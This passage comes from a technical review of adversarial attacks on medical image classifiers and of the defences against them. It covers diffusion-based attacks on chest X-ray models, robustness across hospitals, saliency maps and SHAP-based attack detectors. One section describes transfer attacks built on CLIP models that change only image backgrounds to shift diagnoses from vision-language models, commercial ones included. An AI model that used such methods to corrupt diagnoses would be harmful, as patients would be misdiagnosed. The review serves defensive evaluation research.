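|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | DenseNet | 0.793 | 0.453 | 0.389 |
| Atelectasis | ResNet | 0.756 | 0.745 | 0.565 |
| Atelectasis | EfficientNet | 0.678 | 0.663 | 0.403 |
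| Many diseases | DenseNet | 0.832 | 0.564 | 0.488 |
| Many diseases | ResNet | 0.781 | 0.503 | 0.453 |
| Many diseases | EfficientNet | 0.799 | 0.496 | 0.444 |

The diffusion attack reduced the performance of most of the models to around chance or below. Pal and colleagues conclude that it is stronger than conventional attacks, but their PGD results are too weak to support this. PGD barely affected two of the atelectasis models, even though it left visible noise on the images, whereas Finlayson and colleagues had used PGD to reduce a chest X-ray model's AUC to zero.

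It is also hard to tell how much of the drop comes from the attack itself. Passing an X-ray through a generator changes it even with an ordinary prompt, and the results include no control for this. In the clinical check, a clinician's reading stayed the same after the attack for 95.9% of the atelectasis images but only 73.8% of the multi-disease images. In the multi-disease images whose readings changed, the generator may have altered the visible signs of disease, in which case a different output from the model would not be an error. A clinician may also read the same X-ray differently on two occasions, so some of the changed readings may be unrelated to the attack.

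Pal and colleagues then tried several defences. The AUC before any defence was 0.444, which matches that of the attacked EfficientNet on the multi-disease task. Smoothing the image raised it to 0.458 and JPEG compression to 0.465. Retraining with adversarial images added to the training set raised it more, to 0.494 when they made up 50% of the samples and 0.536 when they made up 75%. The best result recovered about a quarter of the AUC lost to the attack and was still little better than chance.

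The study did not test the retrained model on images from a different generator, so even the modest gain may depend on traces that Stable Diffusion leaves in its output. The paper also does not give the retrained model's AUC on unaltered X-rays, so readers cannot tell how much performance on those images was lost, if any. The retraining was weaker than the method of Mądry and colleagues because it added generated images to a fixed training set, and the paper does not describe computing new attacks as the model changed. This form of retraining helped little in the experiment. Full adversarial training against a generator might do better, but it would require much more computation.

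### Worst cases and ordinary change

A new scanner, a blurred slide or a compressed file can also change an image by more than the budget, but nobody has chosen the change to cause an error. Robust accuracy is the wrong measure for these cases because it counts an image as a failure if an attack finds even one harmful change, however unlikely that change would be in practice.

Probabilistic robustness measures how often a random change leaves the diagnosis correct. For an image $x$ with correct label $y$, it is

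$$R(x)=\Pr_{\delta}\big[f(x+\delta)=y\big],$$

where $\delta$ is drawn at random from a specified range of changes. Suppose one change in 10,000 within that range fools the model. The image's probabilistic robustness is 99.99%, which may be perfectly acceptable for random faults in a scanner. An attacker who can search for the harmful change will still succeed. The result also depends on which changes the researchers include and how likely they make each one.

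*Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao, July 2026) applied this measure to two ordinary ResNets. The paper describes a study of MedMNIST but reports results only for PathMNIST, the tissue-slide collection within it. ResNet-18 was correct on 90.7% of unaltered images. Its probabilistic robustness was 77.0% under changes in colour saturation, 66.0% when the image was out of focus and 40.2% under motion blur. For brightness changes, it was 62.8% in one direction and 76.8% in the other.

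The larger ResNet-50 scored higher on out-of-focus images (72.3%) but almost the same under motion blur (40.7%). A hospital could therefore learn more from testing models on the faults its own equipment produces than from comparing their accuracy on clean images. No model in the study was adversarially trained, so the results cannot show whether such training helps. The MedMNIST-C results of Mouton and colleagues suggest that it sometimes does, although their corruptions were also artificial.

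### Images from another hospital

Moving a model to another hospital can change the equipment, the patients and the way doctors label disease all at once. Few studies have tested adversarially trained models on images from independent hospitals, and even fewer have tested them against adversarial attacks on those images.

Alhamoud and colleagues provide the clearest test. They trained ResNet-50 networks to recognise tumours in tissue images from four hospitals, then tested them on images from a fifth. The adversarially trained versions used either PGD or TRADES, with a budget of 2/255. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

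| Training | Unaltered, first four hospitals | Unaltered, new hospital | AutoAttack, first four hospitals | AutoAttack, new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.5 | 93.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| PGD | 95.3 | 91.4 | 83.3 | 61.0 |
| TRADES | 93.6 | 90.5 | 85.9 | 67.6 |

All three models lost 3 to 4 points of accuracy on unaltered images at the new hospital, so adversarial training made no noticeable difference to that loss. Robust accuracy fell much more, by 22 points with PGD training and 18 with TRADES. A developer who measured it only on images from the original hospitals would have badly overestimated it at the new one. By the break-even calculation used earlier, the PGD-trained model's gain on attacked images outweighs its loss on unaltered ones once attackers alter about 2.6% of images at the original hospitals, or 3.4% at the new one.

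As with the two-class MedMNIST tasks, 61% under AutoAttack is less impressive than it looks because the task has only two classes. The test also covers only one new hospital, and results there varied by several points between training runs.

The same researchers found a clearer drawback on everyday images. For wildlife photographs from unfamiliar locations, PGD training reduced accuracy on unaltered images from 44.1% to 27.5%. Robust accuracy after PGD training was 52.9% at the original locations but only 4.0% at the new ones. In a separate test of certified robustness, the measured similarity between two sets of images did not predict how well the protection carried over from one to the other. A hospital therefore cannot assume that a defence will work just because the hospital's images resemble the training set.

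Other medical evidence is less complete. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues tested on slides from other hospitals, so the resistance they measured at tiny perturbation budgets did extend to independent patients. They did not report matching results on the original collection, which would have shown how much the change of hospitals reduced that resistance. Han and colleagues' second test involved a demanding change of X-ray collection, but they reported it only for unaltered images. Patients in the second collection were on average 14 years younger than those in the training collection, and 2.5% of images had a label for an enlarged heart, compared with 13.4% in training.

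Dong and colleagues started with a version of CLIP, a type of model that learns to match images with text, that had been pre-trained on radiology data. They adversarially trained it further on one large collection of chest X-rays and tested it on others, including PadChest, which covers 192 diseases, many of them rare. They report that robustness can carry over to new data without retraining on it. Together with the tissue results, this suggests that some protection within the trained budget remains at a new hospital. None of these studies shows that adversarial training makes a model more accurate at a new hospital when nobody is attacking it.

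### Vision-language models that users cannot retrain

General vision-language models take an image and a question and reply in text, and some people now use them to read medical images. Many of these models are available only through an online service, so a hospital that uses one cannot train it against attacks and must rely on whatever protection the developer has built in.

Attackers who cannot see a model's parameters must use transfer attacks, in which they build altered images on one model and use them against another. *When Background Matters* (Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues, April 2026) tested such attacks on 1,000 images, including X-rays, MRI scans and photographs of skin. The altered images were built on four openly available versions of CLIP and then shown to six other models: two general models with public parameters, two medical models, and the commercial models GPT-5 and Gemini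 2.5 Pro, which their developers have since replaced. The attack, which had a budget of 16/255, changed only background areas away from the suspected disease and drew the CLIP models' attention towards them.

A language model scored the answers from 0 to 1, giving high scores when the diagnosis had changed but still sounded plausible. The new attack scored 0.79 on InternVL and 0.75 on Qwen2.5-VL, the two general models with public parameters, and 0.68 on the medical model BioMedLlama-Vision, compared with 0.69, 0.66 and 0.62 for the best earlier attack on each. Gemini and the medical model MedVLM-R1 were more resistant. In further tests, scores reached at most 0.48 on Gemini and 0.39 on MedVLM-R1.

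For GPT-5, the paper reports a score that combines the attack's success with the similarity of the images. The new attack scored 0.408. The best earlier attack scored 0.225 according to the text, but the table lists one at 0.330, so the improvement may be much smaller than the text suggests.

These scores do not measure the share of patients who would get a wrong diagnosis. The main results compare attacks with each other and do not include the same judge's scores for the models' answers to unaltered images, so some of the apparent success may be mistakes the models would have made anyway. The attack budget was also large, and with a smaller budget of 4/255 the score fell from 0.74 to 0.43 on Qwen2.5-VL and from 0.48 to 0.33 on Gemini. Three medical interns, supervised by a senior expert, rated the new attack's images as better preserved than those of two rivals, so its changes are less conspicuous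 but not necessarily invisible.

Using several substitute models probably helped. Curl and colleagues found that combining substitutes raised the success of transfer attacks by about 11 points, though only on models without medical training. A perturbation could also affect several diagnostic tools at once if it disrupts a model they share. *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations* describes how developers use one large model, pre-trained on up to millions of slides, as the basis for many diagnostic tasks.

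Users who cannot retrain a model can still process the image before submitting it. When Ghosh and colleagues added noise or applied a compression-based filter, their attack scored only about 0.51 on Qwen2.5-VL and 0.32 on BioMedLlama-Vision. But they had not designed the attack to survive these steps, and an adaptive attacker could include them when building the image.

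## Saliency maps: what they compute and how well they match disease

Saliency maps can expose an attack only if the attack noticeably changes the map as well as the diagnosis. Whether anyone can notice the change depends partly on how the maps behave on unattacked images. Attribution methods measure different things, so they can produce different maps for the same model and X-ray.

### How the main methods assign credit

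Let $S(x)$ be the model's score for a finding in image $x$. The simplest method, the input gradient, gives pixel $i$ the value

$$G_i(x)=\frac{\partial S(x)}{\partial x_i},$$

which is how fast the score rises as that pixel gets brighter. An FGSM attacker computes nearly the same quantity, with the loss in place of the score. The gradient describes only the effect of very small changes. If the score has levelled off, a pixel that did a lot to raise it can have a gradient of zero.

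Integrated gradients avoids this problem by starting from a baseline image $x'$, often a completely black one, and turning it into the real image in small steps:

$$IG_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial S\big(x'+t(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt .$$

The integral averages the pixel's gradient along the path from $x'$ to $x$, and the factor in front is the pixel's total change. The values for all pixels add up to $S(x)-S(x')$, the difference between the two images' scores.

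Grad-CAM uses the network's last set of feature maps instead of the pixels. Each feature map $A_k$ is a coarse grid that records how strongly one learned pattern appears at each position. Djoumessi and Berens (2025), in *Soft-CAM*, give the weight of each map as its average gradient over the $N\times M$ positions. Grad-CAM adds up the weighted maps and keeps the positive values:

$$w_k=\frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S}{\partial A_k(i,j)},\qquad L(i,j)=\max\Big(0,\sum_k w_k A_k(i,j)\Big).$$

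Software then enlarges the result to the size of the image. On a 512-pixel X-ray, each cell of a 16 by 16 grid is 32 pixels wide, so Grad-CAM can show roughly where a small nodule is but not its outline.

Shapley values come from game theory, which uses them to divide a team's winnings among its members. Here the members are $n$ regions of the image. Let $v(T)$ be the score when only the regions in the set $T$ are visible and a baseline covers the rest. If $N$ is the set of all regions, region $i$ receives

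$$\phi_i=\sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-1)!}{n!}\big[v(T\cup\{i\})-v(T)\big].$$

The bracket is the amount that region $i$ adds to the score once the regions in $T$ are visible. The formula averages this amount over every order in which the regions could appear. Calculating it exactly requires $2^n$ scores, or more than a million for 20 regions. SHAP, a widely used family of methods, therefore estimates the values, often from a sample of region sets. Integrated gradients also needs repeated passes through the model, and *Consistent explainable image quality assessment for medical imaging* notes that such methods take much longer than those based on a single gradient.

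### An example with two interacting regions

Congestion in the lungs often appears on an X-ray as an enlarged heart together with cloudy areas in both lungs. Suppose a model measures the heart's enlargement as $h$ and the cloudiness of the lungs as $l$, each from 0 to 1, and computes the score

$$S=2h+6hl .$$

Cloudy lungs count only if the heart is enlarged too. For a patient with $h=1$ and $l=0.5$, the score is 5.

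A region's Shapley value is its average contribution over every order in which the regions can be revealed, starting from a baseline of zero for both regions. If the heart comes first, it adds 2 and the lungs then add 3. If the lungs come first, they add nothing and the heart then adds 5. The Shapley values are therefore 3.5 for the heart and 1.5 for the lungs.

The gradient for the heart is $2+6l=5$, and the gradient for the lungs is $6h=6$.

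| Method | Heart | Lungs | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| Gradient times value | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Integrated gradients | 3.5 | 1.5 | 5 |
| Shapley values | 3.5 | 1.5 | 5 |

The gradient ranks the lungs first and the Shapley values rank the heart first, and both rankings are valid. The gradient is higher for the lungs because a slightly cloudier lung would raise the score more than a slightly larger heart, which is useful for an attacker to know, while the Shapley value is higher for the heart because it accounts for more of this patient's current score. Multiplying each gradient by the region's value doesn't reconcile the two rankings, because it counts the interaction twice. The resulting contributions add up to 8, but the score is 5.

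Integrated gradients matches the Shapley values here because the interaction is a simple product. If the second term were $6hl^2$, integrated gradients would assign two thirds of it to the lungs, while the Shapley values would still split it equally. The result also depends on the baseline. If the baseline had a lung cloudiness of 0.5, perhaps because it was an average of intensive-care patients, this patient's lungs would receive nothing and the heart would receive all 5 points. Two hospitals using different baselines could therefore get different maps from the same method, model and image.

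### Faithfulness, localisation and stability

People call a saliency map "good" for at least three reasons. A map is faithful if it shows what the model used, localises well if it highlights the diseased area, and is stable if irrelevant changes, such as slight noise in the image, barely alter it. *A Framework for Interpretability in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Wang, Karaman and colleagues, 2024) also treats localisation and transparency about the model as separate goals.

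*MedicalPatchNet* (Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a map that is faithful but localises badly. In a hypothetical collection of X-rays, every image with a fracture has the letter R in the corner and every image without one has the letter L. A model could reach high accuracy by reading the letter. A faithful map would then highlight the letter and never the fracture, while a method that highlighted random bones would sometimes hit the fracture and so get a better localisation score. Both papers cite a similar real case, in which Zech and colleagues used such maps to discover that a chest X-ray model was relying on the left and right markers.

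A map can also localise disease well without being faithful to the model. Suppose someone averages the outlines that radiologists have drawn around pneumonia on old X-rays and displays the resulting shape over every new X-ray. This map would be perfectly stable because it never changes, and it would often overlap the disease because pneumonia occurs in the lungs, but it would contain no information about the model.

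Even a faithful map can be unstable. Suppose a model's score is the larger of two patch values, $S=\max(a,b)$. With $a=0.51$ and $b=0.50$, the gradient is 1 for the first patch and 0 for the second. If each value changes by 0.01, to $a=0.50$ and $b=0.51$, the score is still 0.51 but the gradient, which is correct in both cases, moves entirely to the second patch. The Shapley values, with a baseline of zero, change much less, from 0.26 and 0.25 to 0.25 and 0.26. This instability matters for a defence because a change of 0.01 is only about 2.5/255, which ordinary scanner noise could cause.

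Localisation is the easiest of the three to measure because radiologists can mark where the disease is. Researchers often test faithfulness by covering the highlighted patches and checking how much the model's confidence falls. But an X-ray with patches covered looks unlike anything in the training data, so part of the fall may come from the image being unfamiliar.

### Eight methods on chest X-rays

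Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, tested eight methods on two public collections, one of 10,675 X-rays for pneumothorax and one of 14,863 for pneumonia. They tested the input gradient, integrated gradients, a smoothed form of integrated gradients, Grad-CAM, and SmoothGrad, which averages the maps from several noisy copies of the image. The other three were guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients while passing them back through the network; guided Grad-CAM, which combines guided backpropagation with Grad-CAM; and XRAI, which builds on integrated gradients but adds whole regions of the image at a time. None of the eight used Shapley values.

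To measure localisation, they treated the map's value at each pixel as a prediction that the pixel lay within the region the radiologists had marked. Precision is the share of highlighted pixels that fall inside that region, and recall is the share of the region that the map highlights. The area under the precision–recall curve combines the two over all cut-offs for highlighting, and a perfect score is 1. The table compares the best and worst methods with the average of the radiologists' markings and with networks trained specifically to find the disease (U-Net for pneumothorax and RetinaNet for pneumonia).

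| Map | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothed integrated gradients (worst) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| XRAI (best) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Average of past markings | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Network trained to locate disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

The trained networks had an advantage because they had learned from the radiologists' markings. The third row is more informative, because it shows that a fixed shape that did not depend on the patient or the model matched or outperformed every saliency method except XRAI.

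A saliency map can score badly even when it correctly shows what the model relied on. Arun and colleagues point out that a model can infer a probable pneumothorax from a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat the condition, although much of the tube may lie outside the marked area. A map that highlighted the tube would therefore score badly.

They also compared maps from two separately trained networks with the same architecture, using the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images and 0 for images with no structure in common. On the pneumothorax X-rays, XRAI scored highest of the eight saliency methods, at 0.643, and SmoothGrad lowest, at 0.176, while two separately trained U-Nets scored 0.976. On pneumonia, XRAI scored 0.836, above RetinaNet's 0.802, and SmoothGrad scored 0.270. When the two networks had different architectures, XRAI's scores fell to 0.487 on pneumothorax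 and 0.754 on pneumonia.

These figures measure how stable the maps are when the model changes. Equally accurate models can rely on different evidence, so a faithful method may have to give them different maps, and Arun and colleagues accept that the maps need not match. They did not measure how much the map changes when the model stays fixed and the image changes harmlessly, which someone trying to detect attacks needs to know.

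### The randomisation test and objections to it

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed a simple check on faithfulness in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). The test replaces the network's trained parameters with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and computes the map again. If the map still looks like the original once the trained parameters are gone, the method cannot be showing what the model had learned. A second version of the test shuffles the labels of the training images instead.

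Arun and colleagues applied the first version to their X-ray models. As a threshold, they used the average similarity between the maps of 50 random pairs of images. A method passed if randomising the whole network changed its map at least as much as switching to another image would.

| Method | Localised better than the average marking | Randomisation, pneumothorax | Randomisation, pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
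| Input gradient | No | Fail | Pass |
| SmoothGrad | No | Fail | Pass |
| Integrated gradients | No | Fail | Fail |
| Smoothed integrated gradients | No | Fail | Pass |
| Grad-CAM | No | Pass | Pass |
| Guided backpropagation | No | Pass | Pass |
| Guided Grad-CAM | No | Pass | Pass |
| XRAI | Yes | Fail | Fail |

XRAI, the only method that located disease better than the fixed shape did, failed the test on both collections. A developer who chose the method whose maps best matched the disease would have picked one whose maps depended less on the trained model than Grad-CAM's did.

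Passing the test proves little, because a method that turned the parameters into a meaningless pattern would also pass. A failure may also be less telling than it seems, because both maps come from the same X-ray. Even random filters respond to the edges of ribs and lungs, so the maps should look somewhat alike. The threshold, however, comes from pairs of different X-rays, which share fewer edges. This probably puts XRAI at a particular disadvantage, because it builds its map from regions of the image.

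Whether a method passes also depends on the model, the dataset and how much of the network is randomised. Three methods failed on pneumothorax and passed on pneumonia, so each result applies only to a method used with a given model and dataset. Adebayo and colleagues criticised guided backpropagation because its maps barely changed when only the upper layers were randomised, while Arun and colleagues reached their verdict after randomising every layer.

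They also found that, for pneumonia, the maps from SmoothGrad and smoothed integrated gradients matched the radiologists' boxes better when the network had random parameters than when it was trained. For integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, training made no significant difference. So these maps did not mainly reflect what the model had learned about pneumonia.

### Grad-CAM compared with radiologists

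Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, had two radiologists outline ten findings on a set of chest X-rays. Radiologists do not always agree on where a disease begins and ends, so to make the test fair, other radiologists independently outlined the same findings to show how closely one expert matches another. The researchers compared seven saliency methods, including Grad-CAM and integrated gradients, using groups of 30 networks. Grad-CAM with DenseNet121 networks generally did best.

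They used two measures. Overlap, or intersection over union, is the area two outlines share divided by the total area they cover. The hit rate is the share of images in which the map's brightest point falls inside the disease. A map can score well on one measure and badly on the other. In one of their examples, the brightest point was inside the fluid around the lung, but the overlap was only 0.078.

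Grad-CAM's overlap was about a quarter worse on average than the second group of radiologists', and its hit rate was 29.4% worse, with a confidence interval of 15% to 43%. It did worst on single lung lesions, where its overlap was 76% worse. The gap was generally widest for findings that were small, had complicated shapes or appeared in several places. Grad-CAM's overlap was better than the radiologists' for two findings, collapsed lung tissue and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material).

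Diagnostic accuracy did not predict the quality of the map. The model detected tubes, pacemakers and other devices with an AUC of 0.969, but its saliency maps had a hit rate of only 0.357 for them. Saporta and colleagues found that maps localised better when the model was more confident. However, an attacker can make a model fully confident in a wrong answer, so confidence is little help in judging maps under attack.

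The comparison probably overstates how well Grad-CAM would localise disease in hospital use. The main results cover only images in which the model had found the disease, so they leave out maps for missed diagnoses. A single network also localised worse than the group of 30 on all ten findings by overlap, and on six by hit rate. On the other hand, the radiologists knew which findings were present before they started drawing.

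Results from other studies vary widely. *Browser-Based Multi-Cancer Classification Framework Using Depthwise Separable Convolutions for Precision Diagnostics* describes its Grad-CAM maps as closely matching the signs of cancer in sample tissue images, but reports a mean overlap of only 0.08 with experts' outlines. Two areas of equal size with that overlap share only about 15% of their area. A few selected images are therefore poor evidence that a method works. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports a much higher mean overlap of 0.72 and a hit rate of 0.91 on 912 lung CT images. This is surprisingly close for such a coarse method, especially since Saporta and colleagues found small lesions the hardest to localise, so the result needs independent confirmation.

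### Models built to explain themselves

All these methods try to explain a model after training. An alternative is to build the model so that its map is part of the calculation. Wienholt and colleagues' MedicalPatchNet cuts a 512-pixel chest X-ray into 64 square patches and runs the same network on each one separately. If $z_i$ is the score for patch $i$, the score for the whole image is

$$Z=\frac{1}{64}\sum_{i=1}^{64}z_i ,$$

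which the model converts into a probability. No patch can influence the result in any other way, so a map of the patch scores shows exactly how much each patch contributed.

The restriction reduced accuracy only slightly. After training on 223,414 X-rays, the patch model had a mean AUC of 0.902 over 14 findings, compared with 0.911 for an ordinary network of the same type, though it did noticeably worse on pneumonia. The researchers then compared its maps with those from Grad-CAM and a variant, Grad-CAM++, on the X-rays that Saporta and colleagues had prepared. "Scaled" maps multiply each patch score by the predicted probability of the finding.

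| Map | Hit rate | Overlap, including missed findings and false alarms | Overlap, correct detections only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedicalPatchNet, raw | 0.485 | 0.056 | 0.164 |
| MedicalPatchNet, scaled | 0.471 | 0.069 | 0.168 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.376 | 0.052 | 0.227 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.325 | 0.054 | 0.238 |

MedicalPatchNet was better at pointing to the disease but worse at showing its extent. Its hit rate was still far below the radiologists' 0.814. In one X-ray that the models wrongly labelled as pneumothorax, every method highlighted a chest tube, and MedicalPatchNet traced it most clearly. A clinician could tell from that map that the diagnosis was unsound.

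Wienholt and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee has limits. The map shows which patch mattered but not what within it. The model also cannot combine evidence from distant parts of the image, so it could not represent the interaction between heart and lungs in the two-region example unless both fell in the same patch.

Soft-CAM makes a smaller change to an ordinary network. The network turns its final feature maps into a grid of evidence for each diagnosis, then averages the grid to get the score. On retinal photographs, retinal OCT scans and chest X-rays, the modification changed accuracy by about one percentage point at most. An optional penalty during training drives weak evidence values to zero, leaving a sparser map.

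For one of the two networks tested, ResNet-50, the new layout changes less than it appears to. An ordinary ResNet-50 averages each feature map and then takes a weighted sum of the averages. Taking the weighted sum at each position first and averaging afterwards gives the same score:

$$\sum_k w_k\Big(\frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i,j}A_k(i,j)\Big)=\frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i,j}\Big(\sum_k w_kA_k(i,j)\Big).$$

The bracket on the right is Soft-CAM's evidence map. Grad-CAM computes the same map for this network, up to a constant factor and the removal of negative values. Without the penalty, the self-explaining ResNet therefore has much the same map as the ordinary one, and the gain comes from training with the penalty. Grad-CAM can be quite faithful to the last layer of such a network and still localise badly, because each cell of the grid depends on a large area of the original image, so evidence in one cell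 may come from pixels well outside it. MedicalPatchNet avoids this by processing each patch separately from the start.

Djoumessi and Berens tested faithfulness by removing the highlighted patches. The sparse version of Soft-CAM generally did best on the OCT scans and X-rays, while guided backpropagation did best on retinal photographs. As expected from the fracture example, the most faithful maps were not always the best at localisation, judged by how closely they matched clinicians' markings. The clinicians had marked only 65 retinal photographs and 40 OCT scans, so the ranking of methods on those images is uncertain.

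### A noisy baseline for detecting attacks

Ma and colleagues saw the highlighted area shift under attack. That shift would be a useful warning to a clinician if the area were normally on the lesion. But in Wienholt and colleagues' tests on unaltered images, Grad-CAM's brightest point missed the disease in about 62% of cases on average across the ten findings, and MedicalPatchNet's missed it in about 52%. With either method, a clinician who distrusted every map whose brightest point was off the lesion would distrust most of the unaltered images that show disease.

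Software can use saliency maps to detect attacked images even if the maps do not match the disease, as long as maps from clean images resemble each other in some measurable way and maps from attacked images differ from them. Suppose a detector scores how unusual each map is, and an attack raises that score by 0.2 on average. If the scores of clean images have a standard deviation of 0.05, a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of them will catch about 99% of attacked images, assuming both sets of scores follow bell curves of the same width. If the standard deviation is 0.2, a threshold with the same false alarm rate will catch only 26%.

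Saliency maps of clean X-rays vary a lot in at least how well they localise disease. XRAI's localisation score for pneumothorax had a mean of 0.224 and a standard deviation of 0.240. This variation does not necessarily affect what an attack detector measures, and SHAP values may provide a steadier signal for detection. Methods that depend only weakly on the model's parameters have a different problem. An attack can completely change the basis for a model's prediction while barely changing the image, so a map that mostly follows the image's edges would look almost the same as before.

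## Using attributions to detect an attack

The argument for a detector based on attributions has four premises:

1. An attack that changes the diagnosis also changes what the model relies on.
2. The attribution method registers this change.
3. The change stands out from the ordinary variation between patients' images.
4. No attacker can change the diagnosis without causing it.

Researchers usually test the first three together by running standard attacks and counting how many the detector catches. Only an adaptive attack can test whether an attacker can avoid the change.

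### What an attack does to the attributions

The linear model from the worked example shows why the change may be hard to see. In this model, a pixel's SHAP value is its weight multiplied by the difference between the pixel and the baseline. Each of the thousand weak features has a weight of 0.01, so an attack with a budget of 4/255 changes its SHAP value by 0.000157. If the pixel's brightness varies between patients with a standard deviation of 0.1, or about 25 grey levels, its SHAP value varies by 0.001, more than six times as much, so the attack cannot be detected from any single pixel. The sum over all the pixels changes clearly, but it only reflects the model's score, and a healthy patient's X-ray could have the same score. The detector therefore has to find a pattern in the SHAP values that genuine images do not produce.

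An attribution map gives a detector more information when the model is a deep network, because the network's gradients change with the image and the map can change much more than the pixels do. Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019), in *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*, expected the model's answer under attack to depend on an unusual mixture of altered nonrobust features and largely unchanged robust ones.

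One detection method uses SHAP values for the neurons in the network's last hidden layer, not for the pixels. The CIFAR-10 network has 64 such neurons and ten classes, so each image has 640 values, called its signature. In one example, a photograph of a car, altered so the network would classify it as a cat, kept part of the usual car signature and gained part of the cat one. A small network trained on signatures from clean and attacked images told them apart with an AUC of about 0.97, both on CIFAR-10 and on handwritten digits. The AUC was similar for attacks left out of the training, although the training set could still include the same attack under another distance measure.

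Fidel and colleagues did not test an attack adapted to their detector. They thought such an attack would be difficult to build because the SHAP computation is not differentiable, so an attacker would have no gradient to follow.

### SHAP values on chest X-rays

*Attack-agnostic Adversarial Detection on Medical Data Using Explainable Machine Learning* (Watson and Al Moubayed, 2021) applied the idea to medical images. The researchers trained a DenseNet-121, pre-trained on ImageNet, to recognise cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) in MIMIC-CXR, a collection of 377,110 chest X-rays from a Boston hospital. Software extracted the labels from the radiologists' reports. The researchers counted uncertain mentions of cardiomegaly as positive and left out X-rays whose reports did not mention it.

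The model classified 82% of unaltered images correctly. Its accuracy under PGD was 0% because the attack ran on each image until the model misclassified it. The researchers do not report a perturbation budget. They also used a Carlini–Wagner attack with the $L_2$ distance.

They computed a SHAP value for every pixel using GradientSHAP, which approximates these values from the network's gradients. In their sample images, the important pixels clustered in the chest before the attack and were more widely scattered after it. They had predicted that the model would give more weight to the altered parts of an image. This cannot fully explain the scattering, since PGD can alter every pixel, but the samples support the broader premise that an attack changes the pattern of important pixels.

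They built two kinds of detector, supervised and anomaly-based. The supervised detectors learn from SHAP maps of both clean and attacked images. SHAP-MLP is a small network with one hidden layer, and SHAP-Conv is a small convolutional network. The anomaly-based detectors, SHAP-AE and SHAP-VAE, use an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and tries to reconstruct it. The autoencoder trains only on maps of clean images, so it should reconstruct an attacked image's map badly. A support vector machine, a standard classifier, then sets how large an error counts as suspicious. This step uses attacked examples, so the anomaly-based detectors are not completely independent of known attacks.

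The table gives detection accuracy on test sets with equal numbers of clean and attacked images, so guessing would score 50%. Kernel density, a rival method, measures how close an image's internal features are to those of clean images. ML-LOO is an earlier attribution-based detector that masks one feature at a time and records how far the model's confidence falls.

| Detector | Trained and tested on PGD | Trained and tested on Carlini–Wagner | Trained on PGD, tested on Carlini–Wagner | Trained on Carlini–Wagner, tested on PGD |
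|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP-MLP | 99% | 100% | 58% | 46% |
| SHAP-Conv | 100% | 100% | 55% | 65% |
| SHAP-AE | 79% | 79% | 77% | 79% |
| SHAP-VAE | 88% | 85% | 86% | 88% |
| Kernel density | 83% | 84% | 72% | 66% |
| ML-LOO | 78% | 71% | 71% | 71% |

The supervised detectors were nearly perfect against the attack they were trained on and little better than guessing against the other. SHAP-VAE was less accurate than they were on familiar attacks, but it was just as accurate on unfamiliar ones as on familiar ones. Accuracy on unfamiliar attacks matters more to a hospital that cannot know which attack to expect. Watson and Al Moubayed claim an improvement of more than 10 points over earlier methods in all settings, but no single detector achieves this. SHAP-VAE beats kernel density by only 1 to 5 points on familiar attacks, and the supervised detectors are less accurate than SHAP-VAE on unfamiliar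 ones.

SHAP-VAE may also have detected both attacks simply because the model was uncertain about the altered images. PGD stopped as soon as the answer changed, and Carlini–Wagner searches for the smallest change that works, so both probably left many images close to the decision boundary. The noise-based detector of Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska had the same advantage in its tests. SHAP values add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline output, so an unusually uncertain answer affects the map regardless of which pixels are important. If the detector learned to recognise uncertainty, it could miss an attack that made the model confident in the wrong answer.

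### False alarms at a realistic rate of attack

On a balanced test set, accuracy is the average of two rates: the share of attacked images the detector catches and the share of clean images it passes. Watson and Al Moubayed do not report these rates separately. An accuracy of 88% could mean that SHAP-VAE catches 76% of attacks with no false alarms, or that it catches every attack but wrongly flags 24% of clean images.

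Suppose both rates are 88%. If a share $p$ of images are attacked, the share of flagged images that are real attacks is

$$\frac{0.88\,p}{0.88\,p+0.12\,(1-p)} .$$

The table applies this to 100,000 X-rays.

| Rate of attack | Attacks caught | False alarms | Flags that are real attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 8,800 | 10,800 | 45% |
| 1 in 100 | 880 | 11,880 | 6.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 88 | 11,988 | 0.7% |
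| 1 in 10,000 | 9 | 11,999 | 0.07% |

Finlayson and colleagues reported in 2019 that nobody had discovered an adversarial attack in health care, so an attack rate of even 1 in 1,000 images is probably too high for an ordinary hospital. At that rate, staff would have to examine about 137 flagged X-rays to find one attack, and the detector would miss 12% of attacks. The detector could wrongly flag no more than about 0.09% of clean images if half of its flags were to be real attacks and it still caught 88% of them.

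Most of the errors staff found would be ordinary misdiagnoses. The cardiomegaly model is wrong on 18% of unaltered images, so if false alarms fell on them at random, about 2,160 of the 11,988 would be misdiagnoses, roughly 25 for every attack. Correcting these would help patients, but a hospital could find just as many by checking the same number of random X-rays.

False alarms may be more common for X-rays that show disease, though. Of the images that the anomaly-based detectors misjudged, 40% showed cardiomegaly, compared with 29% of the whole dataset. An X-ray with the disease was therefore about 1.6 times as likely to be misjudged as one without it. Patients who needed a prompt diagnosis would be more likely to have it delayed by a false alarm.

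A detector could still be useful where attacks are much more common than in routine care. When an insurer checks claims from a clinic already under suspicion, the attack rate might be 1 in 10, and nearly half the flags would then be correct.

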